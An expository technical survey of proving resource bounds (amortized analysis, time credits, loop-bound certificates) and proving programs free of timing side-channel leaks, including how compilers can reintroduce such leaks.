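AARA can be automated because it searches only for bounds of restricted forms. With polynomial credit, for example, it can't derive an n log n bound for merge sort, only a larger one such as a quadratic. If credit depends only on the list's length, AARA also can't prove that insertion sort needs just n − 1 comparisons when the list is already sorted.

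A person who writes the proof can use any mathematics. One method is separation logic with time credits. Separation logic is a way of proving programs with pointers, in which a statement about a piece of memory also gives the program permission to use it. Time credits extend this to steps, so the statement $n gives permission to take n more steps. One can split $(m + n) into $m and $n, each step uses up $1, and no rule allows copying a credit. To prove the bound for insertion sort, one starts with $n(n − 1)/2, sets aside n − 1 credits for the insertion and gives the rest to the recursive call. Because the credits set aside don't have to be attached to the list items during the recursive call, this proof needs no cost-free type, but it does need a separate proof that the sorted list still has n − 1 items.

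Dall'Olio notes that Haslbeck and Nipkow proved a logic of this kind sound and complete for a small imperative language. Arthur Charguéraud and François Pottier used time credits to verify union-find, a data structure for merging sets. Its average running time per operation grows more slowly than any logarithm, and AARA's usual polynomials can't describe it. Robert Atkey's version, for a language modelled on Java bytecode, is somewhat less flexible so that a linear-programming solver can find the credits.

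Cost-aware type theories go further and treat cost as part of a general mathematical language. In calf, by Yue Niu and colleagues, a program records each unit of cost with an operation similar to tick. The same system can be used to prove that a program correctly sorts n items and that it takes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. Proofs about results can ignore costs, so they can treat insertion sort and merge sort as the same function. Xu and Wang describe calf as a framework for building analyses, whereas their own work provides a specific type system. In Decalf, a later theory, a bound is an inequality between a program and a simpler one that costs at least as much. This helps when a program makes random choices, because its cost is then not a single number.

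An older approach turns the program into a recurrence, an equation that gives the resource use for one input size in terms of smaller sizes. For insertion sort, the recurrence is T(0) = 0 and T(n) = T(n − 1) + (n − 1) for n ≥ 1, which has the solution n(n − 1)/2. For merge sort, the recurrence leads to n log n. Setting up the equation requires knowing that sort returns as many items as it received, which AARA's cost-free type captured implicitly. CoFloCo, a tool that uses recurrences, treats loops and recursive procedures alike. It splits their behaviour into phases and combines the bounds for the phases.

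### A checker for loops

*CrossCheck II* (Dall'Olio, 2026) presents a Clang compiler plugin that computes bounds for C and C++ code meant for real-time use. The plugin looks for a number V, computed from the program's variables, that is at least 1 whenever the loop continues and falls by at least 1 with each iteration. If V is at most K at the start, the loop runs at most K times. For a loop that counts i up from 0 to n, V can be n − i. If the loop body takes at most time W and each test of the loop condition takes time w, the whole loop takes at most K(w + W) + w.

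A solver searches for V, but a separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the solver. The plugin writes a certificate that contains V, the facts that hold on each pass through the loop, and a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies the known inequalities by these numbers and adds them up to get the inequality to be proved, which takes only integer arithmetic. Dall'Olio proved the checker sound in Lean, the language used for lean-zip, but the part that reads certificate files is unverified. To test that part too, he changed single numbers in valid certificates. The checker rejected 1,983 of the 2,029 altered certificates, and the other 46 still gave correct bounds in every test run.

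The plugin did well on code with simple loops. In 29 small benchmark programs for embedded systems, it bounded 142 of 220 loops using the values each program actually passes in, and 131 of those bounds matched the benchmark's own figures. The checker accepted certificates for 161 of the 165 functions with a bound. Results for a library depended heavily on the information the plugin had about the inputs. In Arm's signal-processing library, it bounded 161 of 786 functions without added information, and 616 when Dall'Olio assumed that every size lay between 1 and 1,024 and supplied bounds for two memory routines. Without such a range, a loop whose caller sets the number of iterations has no fixed limit.

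Of 553 programs from a competition for complexity analysers, 147 received a certified bound for all inputs. CoFloCo bounded 264 and another tool, KoAT2, bounded 288, but without certificates that this checker could verify. The plugin found no V for the benchmark's array version of insertion sort. It bounded merge sort on 256 items, but counted each of the 511 calls as merging the full list. It also rejects any function that allocates memory at run time.

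The plugin's translation from C must still be trusted, because Lean checks the proof but no comparable check covers the translation. Anthropic's Claude wrote the plugin and much of the Lean proof. In C, a "static" variable inside a function keeps its value from one call to the next, but the plugin treated such a variable as if every call reset it. A loop that ran longer with each call therefore received a fixed bound, and the checker accepted the certificate, which was valid only for the mistranslated program. Dall'Olio found the mistake by reading the plugin's code and has since corrected it.

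Dall'Olio's remedy is to translate the source a second time, with a simpler program that doesn't use the analysis, and have the checker compare the two results. This would have caught the error. Of the 161 certificates, 152 passed. The second translation is also unverified, so both translations could contain the same mistake. The bound is in abstract units, and converting it to processor cycles takes a separate analysis.

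### Memory that comes back

Running time accumulates, but a program can free memory and reuse it, so the useful memory limit is on the largest amount in use at any one moment. The stack holds the data of unfinished function calls. When a function makes several calls one after another, the stack space they require is the maximum that any one of them needs, not the sum. For example, two successive calls that each need 100 bytes of stack require only 100 bytes in total, because the second reuses the space of the first.

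For the heap, where programs keep lists and other lasting data, one can give each piece of code two numbers (m, n). The code needs m free memory cells to start and, if it starts with m, leaves at least n free at the end. Suppose one step is (5, 3) and the next is (4, 4). Together they need 6 free cells rather than the sum of 9, because the first step leaves at least 4 of the 6 free, which is enough for the second.

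Under these rules, insertion sort needs no extra memory for its list if taking an item off a list also frees the cell that held it. Each step of insert frees a cell and can reuse it to rebuild the list, so the whole insertion needs only one new cell, for the item it adds. The sort already freed a cell when it removed that item, so sort has the type (0, 0), however long the list is. If the program never freed anything, it could allocate up to n(n + 1)/2 cells for a list of n items, or 15 for five items.

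This accounting has a weakness that mirrors the one in functional proofs. The memory bound would still be correct even if the program freed a cell it still needed and destroyed its own data. Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge this in *Mobile Resource Guarantees*, and their more advanced system prevents it by allowing a program to use each variable only once.

Their work was part of Mobile Resource Guarantees (MRG), a project that the European Commission funded from 2002 to 2005. AARA began there as a way to prove limits on heap use. The aim was to let someone with a handheld device, for example, know that a downloaded program would fit in its memory. Aspinall, Gilmore and colleagues (2004) explain in *Mobile Resource Guarantees for Smart Devices* that a proof of a memory limit doesn't depend on trusting whoever supplied it, unlike a cryptographic signature, which certifies the code's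 origin. The usual alternative is to monitor the program and stop it if it uses too much memory. Aspinall and colleagues object that this wastes the resources the program has already used, that the monitoring itself uses resources, and that programmers have to write code to recover from the failure.

In MRG, the author writes a program in a functional language called Camelot. The compiler infers a heap bound, translates the program into Java bytecode, and generates a proof of the bound for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The recipient's machine checks the proof against the bytecode before running the program, so a bad proof from a dishonest author would fail. The proofs took up about 22% to 32% as much space as the code. However, the recipient had to run all of Isabelle/HOL, which suited a fairly powerful computer better than a handheld one.

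Requiring such a proof would have exposed the memory fault in lean-zip, because nobody could have proved a bound on its parser's memory use in terms of the archive's actual size.

### Why no method bounds every program

Every existing method fails on some efficient programs, and no future method can avoid this entirely. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. It is also impossible to decide, for every program, whether it has a polynomial bound, even among programs that always stop.

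Given any program P, we can build a program Q that takes a list of n items and runs P for n steps. Q then stops if P hasn't finished, and otherwise counts to 2^n before stopping. Q's running time therefore grows in proportion to n if P never finishes, but is exponential for every long enough list if P does finish. A method that could always tell whether Q has a polynomial bound could also always tell whether P finishes, which no method can do. Dall'Olio points out that a related limit applies even to loops that use only addition and multiplication of integers, because predicting their exact behaviour is also undecidable in general.

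A sound method must therefore reject some good programs. Sannella and colleagues accepted this in MRG, where a program could stay within its memory limit and still get no certificate. A rejection doesn't show that a program is slow or malicious, but the recipient can still decline to run it and ask for a version with a proof. When an AI writes the code, getting another version may take very little effort.

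## How can it be proved that a program does not leak a secret?

A program can stay within a resource bound and still leak a secret. The early-stopping password check never makes more than eight comparisons, but the number it makes depends on the password. Proving that there is no such leak requires comparing what an observer sees when only the password changes.

Whoever wants such a proof first labels each input public or secret. An attacker may know the public inputs, or even choose them. Let s1 =L s2 mean that two states agree on everything public (L stands for "low" security). Fromherz, in *Side-Channel Attacks and Non-Interference*, gives the standard definition of noninterference for a program p:

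```
if    s1 =L s2,  and p takes s1 to s1′ and s2 to s2′,
then  s1′ =L s2′
```

If two runs start with the same public data, they must end with the same public data, whatever the secrets were. The program "if x = 1 then y := 1 else y := 0" violates this when x is secret and y is public, although it never copies x into y.

This definition covers only final values, so Fromherz adds a leakage trace to cover timing as well. Each branch appends Branch(b) to the trace, where b is the outcome, and each memory access appends Access(n), where n is the address.

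```
if    s1 =L s2,  and p takes s1 to s1′ with trace l1 and s2 to s2′ with trace l2,
then  s1′ =L s2′  and  l1 = l2
```

A program is constant time if l1 = l2 for every such pair of runs. What goes into the trace can vary. *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2016) calls the list of what is recorded a leakage model and gives a version that also records the size of the numbers in a division, because some processors take longer to divide larger numbers. Secret-dependent divisions have caused real leaks, for example in implementations of the encryption scheme Kyber.

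Fixing a leak in one part of the trace can easily create one in another. Almeida and colleagues give the example of a function that copies a piece of an array and must keep the piece's starting position secret. The first version uses a branch to test whether each item belongs to the piece, so the branch outcomes reveal the position. The second replaces the branch with bit arithmetic, but it keeps writing to the first output slot until it reaches the piece, so the addresses reveal the position. The third goes through every output slot for every input item. Its trace is the same wherever the piece starts, but copying 20 items out of 1,000 takes 20,000 steps instead of 1,000.

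### Why checking single runs is not enough

Functional correctness concerns one run at a time, and the specification either allows or forbids that run's pair of input and output. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a requirement of this kind a trace property, and a requirement on a program's whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Noninterference is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the program does in other runs.

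Suppose an observer can only count comparisons. Programs A, B and C all return 0. A always makes one comparison, B always makes eight, and C makes one if a secret bit is 0 and eight if it is 1. A and B leak nothing, so a check for leaks should accept all their runs. But every run of C looks exactly like a run of A or B with the same input, so a check that examines runs one by one must also accept C, although C reveals the bit.

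One way to avoid this problem is to fix the trace in advance. A tool for single runs can prove that every run makes exactly eight comparisons, in which case no two runs can differ. But program A fails this requirement, even though it is just as safe as B. Constant time allows any trace, as long as the public inputs determine it.

Two runs are always enough to show a violation of noninterference. Some hyperproperties are harder to check, such as a limit on a system's mean response time, which depends on all its runs together. Most verification tools handle only single runs, and so do the standard temporal logics, which engineers use to state how a system should behave over time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) ext  ended these logics so that a formula can refer to several runs at once.

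### Proving the repaired password check

Suppose the guess is "cardinal" and the password is either "building" or "computer". Leaving out the loop's own tests, the early-stopping check produces these traces:

```
building:  Access(guess[1]) Access(password[1]) Branch(different)
computer:  Access(guess[1]) Access(password[1]) Branch(same)
           Access(guess[2]) Access(password[2]) Branch(different)
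```

The public input is the same but the traces differ, so the check is not constant time. The repaired version reads every letter and combines the differences:

```
d = 0
for i = 1 to 8:
    d = d OR (guess[i] XOR password[i])
return d = 0
```

XOR gives zero if two letters are equal and a nonzero number otherwise. OR keeps every bit that any round has set, so d is zero at the end exactly when all eight letters agree.

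The proof that this version is constant time compares two runs with the same guess and any two passwords, and shows by induction that their traces are equal after k rounds, for every k up to 8. Before the first round, both traces are empty. If the traces are equal after k rounds, with k less than 8, both runs then test whether k + 1 ≤ 8, with the same result, and read guess[k + 1] and password[k + 1]. The addresses are the same in both runs because the position of the arrays in memory is public. XOR and OR add nothing to the trace, so the traces are equal after k + 1 rounds. After the eighth round, both runs fail the loop test and stop.

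Every password therefore produces the same 25 entries, made up of nine loop tests and 16 reads. The value of d can differ between the runs, but no branch or address depends on it.

The last line still needs care, because a compiler might turn "d = 0" into a branch. In *FaCT*, Cauligi, Soeller and colleagues (2019) show how the cryptographic library libsodium avoids this. It returns (1 & ((d - 1) >> 8)) - 1, where >> 8 moves the bits eight places to the right. If d is 0, then d − 1 has every bit set, so the last bit is still 1 after the move and the result is 0. If d is between 1 and 255, then d − 1 fits into eight bits, so the move leaves 0 and the result is −1.

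The proof also treats the password's length as public. Fromherz's example of a leaky check first compares the two lengths and returns immediately if they differ, which reveals the password's length.

### Leaks that a program needs

The repaired check has only one trace, but it still violates noninterference if the answer is public, because the guess "computer" gives true for one password and false for another. Any useful login has this problem. Encryption has it too, because the encrypted message depends on the secret key and the program has to send it over a public network.

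Programs like these need declassification, which is explicit permission to reveal specific information derived from a secret. In the language FaCT, the programmer writes "declassify" around an expression, and the compiler treats its value as public. Almeida and colleagues instead let the user declare certain outputs public. Their definition compares the traces of two runs only if the runs have the same public inputs and the same public outputs.

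Under this definition, the early-stopping check is still insecure. The guess "cardinal" is wrong for both "building" and "computer", so the outputs are the same but the traces differ. The repaired check passes, even if the program then branches on whether the login succeeded, because the answer already reveals that. Cryptographic libraries rely on the same exception. For example, a function in the NaCl library checks whether an encrypted message is authentic and skips decryption if it isn't. This branch depends on the secret key, but the function reports the failure to its caller anyway.

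A tool can prove that a program leaks nothing beyond its declared outputs, but someone has to decide whether those outputs are safe to reveal. Almeida and colleagues verified an OpenSSL function that checks the padding of a message decrypted with RSA. It returns the message's length, or −1 if the padding is wrong. They declared this result public and called the leak "unavoidable" and hence benign, because the function's existing interface requires it. But an unavoidable leak can still be harmful. Cauligi and colleagues describe a different function, in older versions of OpenSSL, that returned early if a packet's padding was wrong. Attackers could use the timing to recover the session key. Whether it is safe to reveal a padding error depends on how the rest of the protocol handles it.

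An AI-written program that declassified the password itself could pass the check, so a person needs to read every declassification, even if a machine checks everything else.

### Types for secret data

Information-flow types put the public and secret labels into the programming language. The result of an operation is secret if any of its inputs is secret. The program may not store a secret value in a public variable, or assign to a public variable inside a branch whose condition is secret. This last rule excludes the example with x and y. To enforce constant time, the type system also forbids secret branch conditions, secret array indices and variable-time operations on secrets.

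Some existing languages can enforce much of this without a new type checker. Fromherz describes a type of secret integers that offers addition and multiplication but no comparison or division. The module that defines the type hides the fact that these are ordinary integers, so code outside it that branches on "n1 > n2" doesn't compile. The type disappears during compilation, so it adds no run-time overhead.

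A program that passes a sound type system of this kind is constant time in the source language for inputs of every size. The checker only tracks labels, so it never has to compare two runs, but for the same reason it raises false alarms. For example, it rejects the array access table[s − s] if s is secret, even though the access always reads the first element. Almeida and colleagues give a more realistic example from a library for fixed-point arithmetic, where a loop stops at the first zero byte of an array that may contain secrets. Whenever the program runs this loop, all the bytes up to that point are public, so nothing leaks, but a checker that gives the whole array one label would reject it.

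Programmers who have to avoid secret branches usually rewrite them by hand. For example, they replace "if (secret) x = e" with

```
x = (-secret & e) | (secret - 1) & x
```

If secret is 1, then −secret has every bit set and keeps e, while secret − 1 is zero and removes the old x. If secret is 0, the old x stays. Such code is hard to read and easy to get wrong. According to Cauligi and colleagues, an attempt to fix one timing attack on the web encryption protocol TLS led to another, Lucky 13, in OpenSSL, whose fix introduced yet another vulnerability.

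FaCT does this rewriting automatically. The programmer labels the data and writes ordinary branches, and the compiler converts those that depend on secrets. It turns the early-stopping comparison into roughly the repaired version, with a hidden variable that records the result until the loop ends. FaCT rejects secret array indices, because hiding which element the program uses would require going through the whole array. It also rejects code that would become unsafe without its branches. For example, if only a secret condition stops a program from reading past the end of an array, removing the branch would make the program read there every time.

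Cauligi and colleagues proved that the conversion preserves a program's results and makes it constant time. They rewrote seven routines from three cryptographic libraries in FaCT. The proof covers only the unoptimised versions, which were 16% to 346% slower than the C originals. The versions optimised by the Clang compiler ran between 5% slower and 21% faster than C, but Cauligi and colleagues only tested these for leaks.

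### Two runs in one program

Another approach is to turn the pair of runs into a single program that an ordinary verifier can handle. In self-composition, the new program runs the original twice in sequence, on separate copies of its memory. It assumes at the start that the public inputs are equal and asserts at the end that the traces are equal. This method is exact in theory but hard to use, because the verifier has to relate each step of the first run to a much later step of the second.

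Almeida and colleagues avoid this by running the two copies in lockstep. Their tool, ct-verif, builds a product program, in which each statement appears next to its copy. For the early-stopping check, the product looks roughly like this, with a prime marking the second copy:

```
assume guess = guess′
for i = 1 to 8:
    assert (guess[i] ≠ password[i]) = (guess′[i] ≠ password′[i])
    if guess[i] ≠ password[i]: return
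```

The assertion fails for "building" and "computer" in the first round. In the repaired version, the only assertions are that the loop tests and addresses agree, and these follow from i = i′. Ct-verif finds such equalities automatically, and they are usually enough to handle loops.

Lockstep works because two runs of a constant-time program must take the same path, so a program whose runs can diverge already violates the rule. The product therefore has no more paths than the original program. If the user allows a branch to depend on a public output, ct-verif lets the two copies take different paths there, records both traces and compares them afterwards.

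Almeida and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Coq that, for a simple language and without public outputs, a program is constant time exactly when no assertion in its product can fail. The method therefore gives no false alarms in theory, but ct-verif can raise them in practice when it fails to find a fact that the proof needs. In NaCl's SHA-256 function, one block of memory holds both public and secret values, and ct-verif couldn't separate them without extra assumptions. For the loop in the fixed-point library, which a type system would reject, a person had to supply the missing fact.

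Ct-verif checked OpenSSL's decryption code for TLS records in about 30 seconds, but the check excluded the encryption function AES and the hash function SHA-1, which OpenSSL implements in assembly. OpenSSL's AES makes secret-dependent memory accesses, so the whole procedure was not constant time. Ct-verif also doesn't record the size of the numbers in a division. *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) describes ct-verif as apparently the only publicly available tool based on self-composition in active use.

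### Searching for two passwords that differ

Ct-verif checks LLVM code, an intermediate form that the compiler later turns into machine instructions. *Binsec/Rel* (Daniel, Bardin and Rezk, 2019) checks the machine code itself using symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols instead of actual values. At each branch, symbolic execution uses a solver to find which outcomes are possible and then follows each of them.

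Binsec/Rel follows two runs at once. It represents a public value by one symbol, which both runs share, and a secret by a pair. In the early-stopping check, let g be the first letter of the guess and let p and p′ be the first letters of the two passwords. At the first branch, the tool asks the solver whether this formula can be true:

```
(g ≠ p)  ≠  (g ≠ p′)
```

It can, for example if g = c, p = b and p′ = c. The solver returns these values, which give the user a concrete pair of inputs that demonstrates the leak. In the repaired check, every branch condition and address contains only shared symbols, so the tool can check for leaks without calling the solver.

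On machine code, it is hard to keep public values shared because a program's memory is one large array. Storing a single secret in it splits the whole array into a pair, so every later read looks as if it might depend on the secret. For each read, Binsec/Rel looks back through the program's earlier writes to find the value stored at that address. On an implementation of the Curve25519 encryption method, two simpler versions of symbolic execution got through at most 13,000 instructions before timing out after an hour. Binsec/Rel got through 10 million in less than 20 minutes and proved the program constant time without calling the solver.

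Daniel and colleagues tested 338 samples of cryptographic code. They proved 296 constant time and found leaks in the other 42, including three that earlier analyses had missed. They also proved that every leak their method reports corresponds to two possible runs, so false alarms can only come from the labels or the leakage model. Permitted leaks are one likely source of false alarms, because the researchers' definition of constant time makes no exception for public outputs.

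However, each proof covers only fixed input sizes, so a proof for 32-byte messages doesn't cover 33-byte ones. Fixing the sizes keeps the number of loop iterations finite, which lets the tool explore every path. If it stops before exploring them all, it has only shown that there are no leaks up to that point.

A missing label can cause a false alarm in ct-verif, which treats an input as secret unless the user marks it public. In Binsec/Rel, a missing label can hide a leak, because the tool treats memory as public unless the user marks it secret.

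An extended version, *Binsec/Rel* (2022), also checks whether programs erase secrets from memory. Ledger (2024) packaged the constant-time check so that developers of Rust libraries can run it automatically whenever the code changes. Ledger notes that the result is sound only if the time an instruction takes doesn't depend on the values it works on.

### Exact costs instead of equal traces

In *Verifying and Synthesizing Constant-Resource Implementations with Types*, Ngo, Dehesa-Azuara and colleagues aim for a different property, that secrets don't affect the total resources a run uses. They use the exact form of amortized resource analysis (AARA), in which a program must use up all its credit by the time it finishes. Because the credit depends only on the sizes of the inputs, the total resource use does too.

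Suppose the early-stopping check uses 5 units to compare each pair of letters and 1 unit when it reaches the end. Let each letter of the password contribute *a* units to the budget, and let the caller supply *d* more.

- At the end of the password, the program has d units and spends 1, so d = 1.
- If two letters match, the program has a + d, spends 5 and must have exactly d left, so a = 5.
- If they differ, the program returns at once. The remaining letters must then carry no credit, so a = 0.

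No value of a satisfies both of the last two conditions, so the type system rejects the program. Ordinary AARA would accept it with a = 5, because an upper bound allows leftover credit.

The same analysis can repair the program. The programmer adds an instruction called "consume" before the early return, and the solver calculates how many units the instruction must use. If an eight-letter guess is wrong in the first letter, the program has used 5 units, and "consume" uses the other 36. Every run then uses 5 × 8 + 1 = 41 units, which is the most the original could use, so the worst case doesn't get slower.

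Requiring every part of a program to have a constant cost would be too strict, because cost may safely depend on public data. Ngo and colleagues therefore combine the analysis with information-flow types, and require exact costs only where secrets are involved. They also allow costs to balance out over a larger block of code. In the following function, rev reverses a list and takes one step per item:

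```
f(b, x, y) =
  if b: reverse y, and let z = x
  else: reverse x, and let z = y
  rev(z)
```

The two branches take different numbers of steps if x and y differ in length, but the whole function always takes length(x) + length(y) steps. Ngo and colleagues' type system can prove this, whereas a rule that forbids branching on secrets would reject the function if b is secret. When they published the work, their tool could prove exact resource use, but they were still connecting it to the information-flow types.

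Typical false alarms are functions whose cost is constant, but for a reason that the credit on their inputs can't express. A more important limitation is that the guarantee covers only the total cost in the model, so it assumes an attacker who sees nothing else. The padded password check still branches on the password, and its leakage trace still differs between "building" and "computer". If the padding doesn't read the remaining letters, the old paging attacks would still work against it.

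### Measuring real runs

Statistical tools skip the model and use a clock. Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?*, present dudect, which runs a function many times on two classes of input and compares the average times. For a password check, one class could contain the correct password and the other random guesses. The tool calculates Welch's t statistic,

```
t = (m1 − m2) / √(v1/n1 + v2/n2)
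```

where m is the mean time for a class, v the variance and n the number of measurements. If there is a real difference in the means, t grows roughly with the square root of the number of measurements. Detecting a difference ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many.

Reparaz and colleagues take a value above 10 to mean there is most likely a leak. An ordinary password comparison reached 1,271 after 370,000 measurements, while a constant-time comparison was still at 2.8 after 70 million. An encryption routine with a deliberate leak seemed harmless after about 10,000 measurements, with a value of 0.36, but exceeded 10 after about 20,000.

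Dudect tests the actual program on the actual processor, so it can find leaks that a formal model leaves out. But it can't prove that a program has no leaks, as Reparaz and colleagues say. More measurements might reveal a smaller leak, and other inputs might reveal a different one. If a program runs slowly for only one password in a billion, the test will almost certainly miss the leak unless the tester chooses that password. CRoCS, a research group that catalogues such tools, adds that dudect can't tell apart two paths through a program that take the same time.

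TIMECOP also tests individual runs, but it tracks secret data instead of measuring time. It marks secrets as uninitialised memory and runs the program under Valgrind, a memory checker that warns when a branch or address depends on uninitialised data. The warning points to the line responsible, which a t statistic can't do. But TIMECOP checks only the paths that the test runs take, so it may miss leaks on other paths. Almeida and colleagues say that ctgrind, an older tool based on Valgrind, can both miss leaks and raise false alarms. *Constant time testing*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, recommends starting with dudect, using TIMECOP to find the cause of any leak, and adding formal verification where the stakes are high.

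### Tolerating small leaks

Exact equality can be stricter than necessary. If a program's running time varies by a few processor cycles and the attacker is at the other end of a slow network, noise may hide the difference. Chen, Feng and Dillig, in *Precise Detection of Side-Channel Vulnerabilities using Quantitative Cartesian Hoare Logic*, therefore propose ε-bounded noninterference. Let R(a) be the cost of running the program on input a. For any two inputs a1 and a2 with the same public part, the program must satisfy

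```
|R(a1) − R(a2)| ≤ ε
```

Setting ε, the allowed difference in resource use between two runs, to zero requires both runs to use the same amount. The tool Themis first follows secret data to find the suspicious parts of a program, then compares two runs of those parts in lockstep. It has found previously unknown leaks in widely used Java programs.

One of their examples is a function that raises a number to a secret power. It does one squaring for each bit of the exponent and an extra multiplication if the bit is 1. The difference in cost grows with the number of 1 bits, so no fixed ε is large enough for exponents of every length. The costs become equal if the function also does the extra multiplication for 0 bits and throws away the result. As with the padded password check, the branch still depends on the secret, so this repair only works against an attacker who sees nothing but the total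 cost.

Choosing ε requires guessing how many measurements an attacker can make, because averaging them removes noise. Ngo and colleagues instead measure a leak by the number of bits it can reveal. If a program's resource use is always a whole number between l and u, an observer can see at most u − l + 1 different values, so one run reveals at most log2(u − l + 1) bits. AARA can compute u, and Ngo and colleagues adapted it to also compute l.

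The early-stopping check makes between one and eight comparisons, so its running time reveals at most three bits per guess. An eight-letter password contains about 38 bits. At three bits per guess, 13 guesses could be enough, but the real attack may need up to 208 because most guesses fail at the first comparison and reveal much less. Even with ε = 1, a program could reveal a different bit on each run, and so reveal a 256-bit key in 256 runs. A limit per run therefore protects a secret only if something also limits the number of runs, such as a login that locks after a few wrong passwords.

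## Do the proofs survive compilation?

Most of the methods above prove something about source code or a compiler's intermediate code, but the processor runs machine code. The compiler tries to make the program faster as it translates it, and may change anything that the source language's semantics doesn't specify. For C, that includes the program's running time, its branches and many of its memory accesses.

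### How an optimizer reopens a leak

Suppose a program has to fetch one of eight table entries without revealing which. Reading table[secret] directly would put the secret address into the leakage trace. The constant-time version reads all eight entries and uses a mask to keep one of them:

```
result = 0
for i = 0 to 7:
    mask = -(i = secret)          (every bit set if equal, otherwise 0)
    result = result OR (table[i] AND mask)
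```

Its trace has the same eight reads for every secret. Trail of Bits' *[RFC] Constant-Time Coding Support*, a 2025 proposal to the developers of the compiler framework LLVM, shows what became of a C version of this loop. Clang, LLVM's C compiler, turned it into machine code that works like this:

```
result = 0
for i = 0 to 7:
    if i = secret: t = table[i]
    else:          t = 0
    result = result OR t
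```

The optimization saves seven reads without changing the result, but now anyone who sees the trace learns the secret. If the secret is 2, the program takes a different branch in the third round and reads only table[2], whereas if the secret is 5, it does so in the sixth round and reads only table[5].

LLVM can turn the mask arithmetic into a branch in several steps. An early optimization called InstCombine recognizes the arithmetic as a choice between two values and replaces it with a single instruction, select. A later stage translates select for the target processor. On x86-64, the architecture of most PCs, select may become a conditional move, which copies a value or keeps the old one without branching. That would be safe, but another optimization can turn the conditional move into a branch.

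Even a conditional move can leak a secret if the compiler uses it to select an address instead of a value. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain et al., 2024) reports an example in the cryptographic library BearSSL. The source code reads two values and uses a mask to keep one. LLVM compiled this into a conditional move that selects one of the two addresses, followed by a read from that address. The machine code doesn't branch on the secret, but the address it reads depends on the secret.

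A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof that its output preserves stated properties of the source program. If the only stated property is that the results stay the same, a verified compiler could do all of this too.

### How often compilers do this

Schneider and colleagues at ETH Zurich compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures. They used GCC and LLVM, going back to version 5 of each, at up to seven optimization levels, and got 5,716 working binaries. They then ran each cryptographic routine several times in an emulator, with different keys but the same random numbers, and compared the traces. They tried to filter out leaks that were already in the source code.

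The compiler had introduced at least one secret-dependent branch in 429 binaries (7.5%) and at least one secret-dependent memory access in 368 (6.4%). Five of the eight libraries were affected: BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL* and Libsodium. The paper reports 13,341 secret-dependent operations in total, but most of these are repeats. In Botan's code for MIPS processors, for instance, the same few faults turned up more than a hundred times in each experiment, while Libsodium had only two.

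HACL* is the most instructive case because its developers had formally verified that its source code was free of such leaks. One of its functions uses a mask to select between two values. When compiling for RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, three versions of LLVM replaced the mask with branches whenever optimization was on. The proof was still valid, but only for the source code.

Compilers introduced more leaks on less common architectures than on x86-64 and 64-bit ARM, and newer compilers introduced more than older ones. Switching optimization off removed some leaks but not all. For example, Botan adds 128-bit numbers in two halves and then adds the carry, which is either 0 or 1. Even with optimization off, GCC produced code for MIPS and 32-bit x86 that leaks the carry by skipping the last addition when it is 0.

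The percentages describe combinations of compilers, settings and processors, many of them rarely used, so they don't estimate how much deployed software leaks. Schneider and colleagues also didn't assess whether an attacker could exploit each leak. But they may have missed some leaks, because they ran each routine only a few times and ignored variable-time instructions such as division.

In *CT-LLVM*, Zhang and Barthe instead tried to prove that as many functions as possible are constant time. Their tool runs inside LLVM while a library compiles. It treats every function argument as secret, so nobody has to label the secrets, and checks whether any value that depends on an argument is used in a way that breaks the constant-time rules.

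In a test on nine libraries with about 43,000 functions in total, the tool could analyse 36% of a library's functions on average, and it proved 61% of those constant time, or roughly 22% of all functions. The share it could analyse ranged from 17% for s2n-tls to 70% for BearSSL. When it couldn't analyse a function, this was usually because the function calls code through a pointer or in another file, which the tool can't follow.

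Not all the functions that the tool rejects leak. In an implementation of Kyber, it proved 30 of 41 functions constant time and rejected the other 11. Five of those draw random numbers until one falls within a range, which is safe under a probabilistic definition of constant time. Four contained a select instruction, which LLVM turned back into bit arithmetic in every case Zhang and Barthe tried. One would reveal only the length of an array, and one was a false alarm.

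Zhang and Barthe also found that all the leaks Schneider and colleagues had traced to LLVM pass through the select instruction. In eight of the nine libraries, between 5% and 19% of the functions they analysed contained a select after full optimization. Some of these selects came from earlier repairs to leaky code. The wolfSSL developers had fixed a leaky table lookup by always reading both memory blocks that could hold the entry and masking one result. LLVM turned the mask into a select, and the leak came back when the code was compiled with an option that forces conditional moves into branches. Few people would set that option, so this case shows only that LLVM can undo the repair. An older version of Clang, targeting an old 32-bit processor, produced a branch in a BoringSSL function without the option.

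### Remedies without a proof

One remedy is to check the machine code directly, for example with Binsec/Rel, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. But the result applies to a single binary, so someone has to repeat the check after each compiler update and for each type of processor.

Another approach is to switch off the optimizations that cause the trouble. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) identify them and show how to disable them without modifying the compiler. Trail of Bits considers this generally impractical, because cryptographic code usually runs among other code that needs those optimizations. Some developers instead write the critical selections in assembly. The Rust library project RustCrypto does this for x86 and ARM processors, and offers a fallback without guarantees for others.

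Trail of Bits' own proposal is an intrinsic, which is a function that the compiler itself provides. The programmer replaces the mask with

```
result = __builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b)
```

and LLVM represents this by a special instruction that its optimizations leave alone. As Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* explains, the instruction becomes a conditional move on x86-64, the equivalent instruction on 64-bit ARM, and bit arithmetic on processors that have neither. In early tests at ETH Zurich, the code stayed constant time at every optimization level tried. No proof backs this up, though, and in the discussion of the proposal Trail of Bits acknowledged that on some processors, such as RISC-V, a late stage of the compiler might still produce a branch.

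The intrinsic protects only the selections that a programmer marks. It doesn't protect a division that depends on a secret, or stop the program from branching on the selected value afterwards. It also doesn't help anyone who compiles with GCC. Friedman (2025), in *[ConstantTime][Clang] Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, was still "generally skeptical of this approach" when reviewing the code for Clang. Friedman, an LLVM developer, had argued that the compiler needs a separate type for secret values, with a fixed list of permitted operations. He thought that suppressing one or two optimizations would probably solve 99% of the problems, but that cryptographers might not be content with that. Another participant replied that people who write cryptography in C would be thrilled with 99%.

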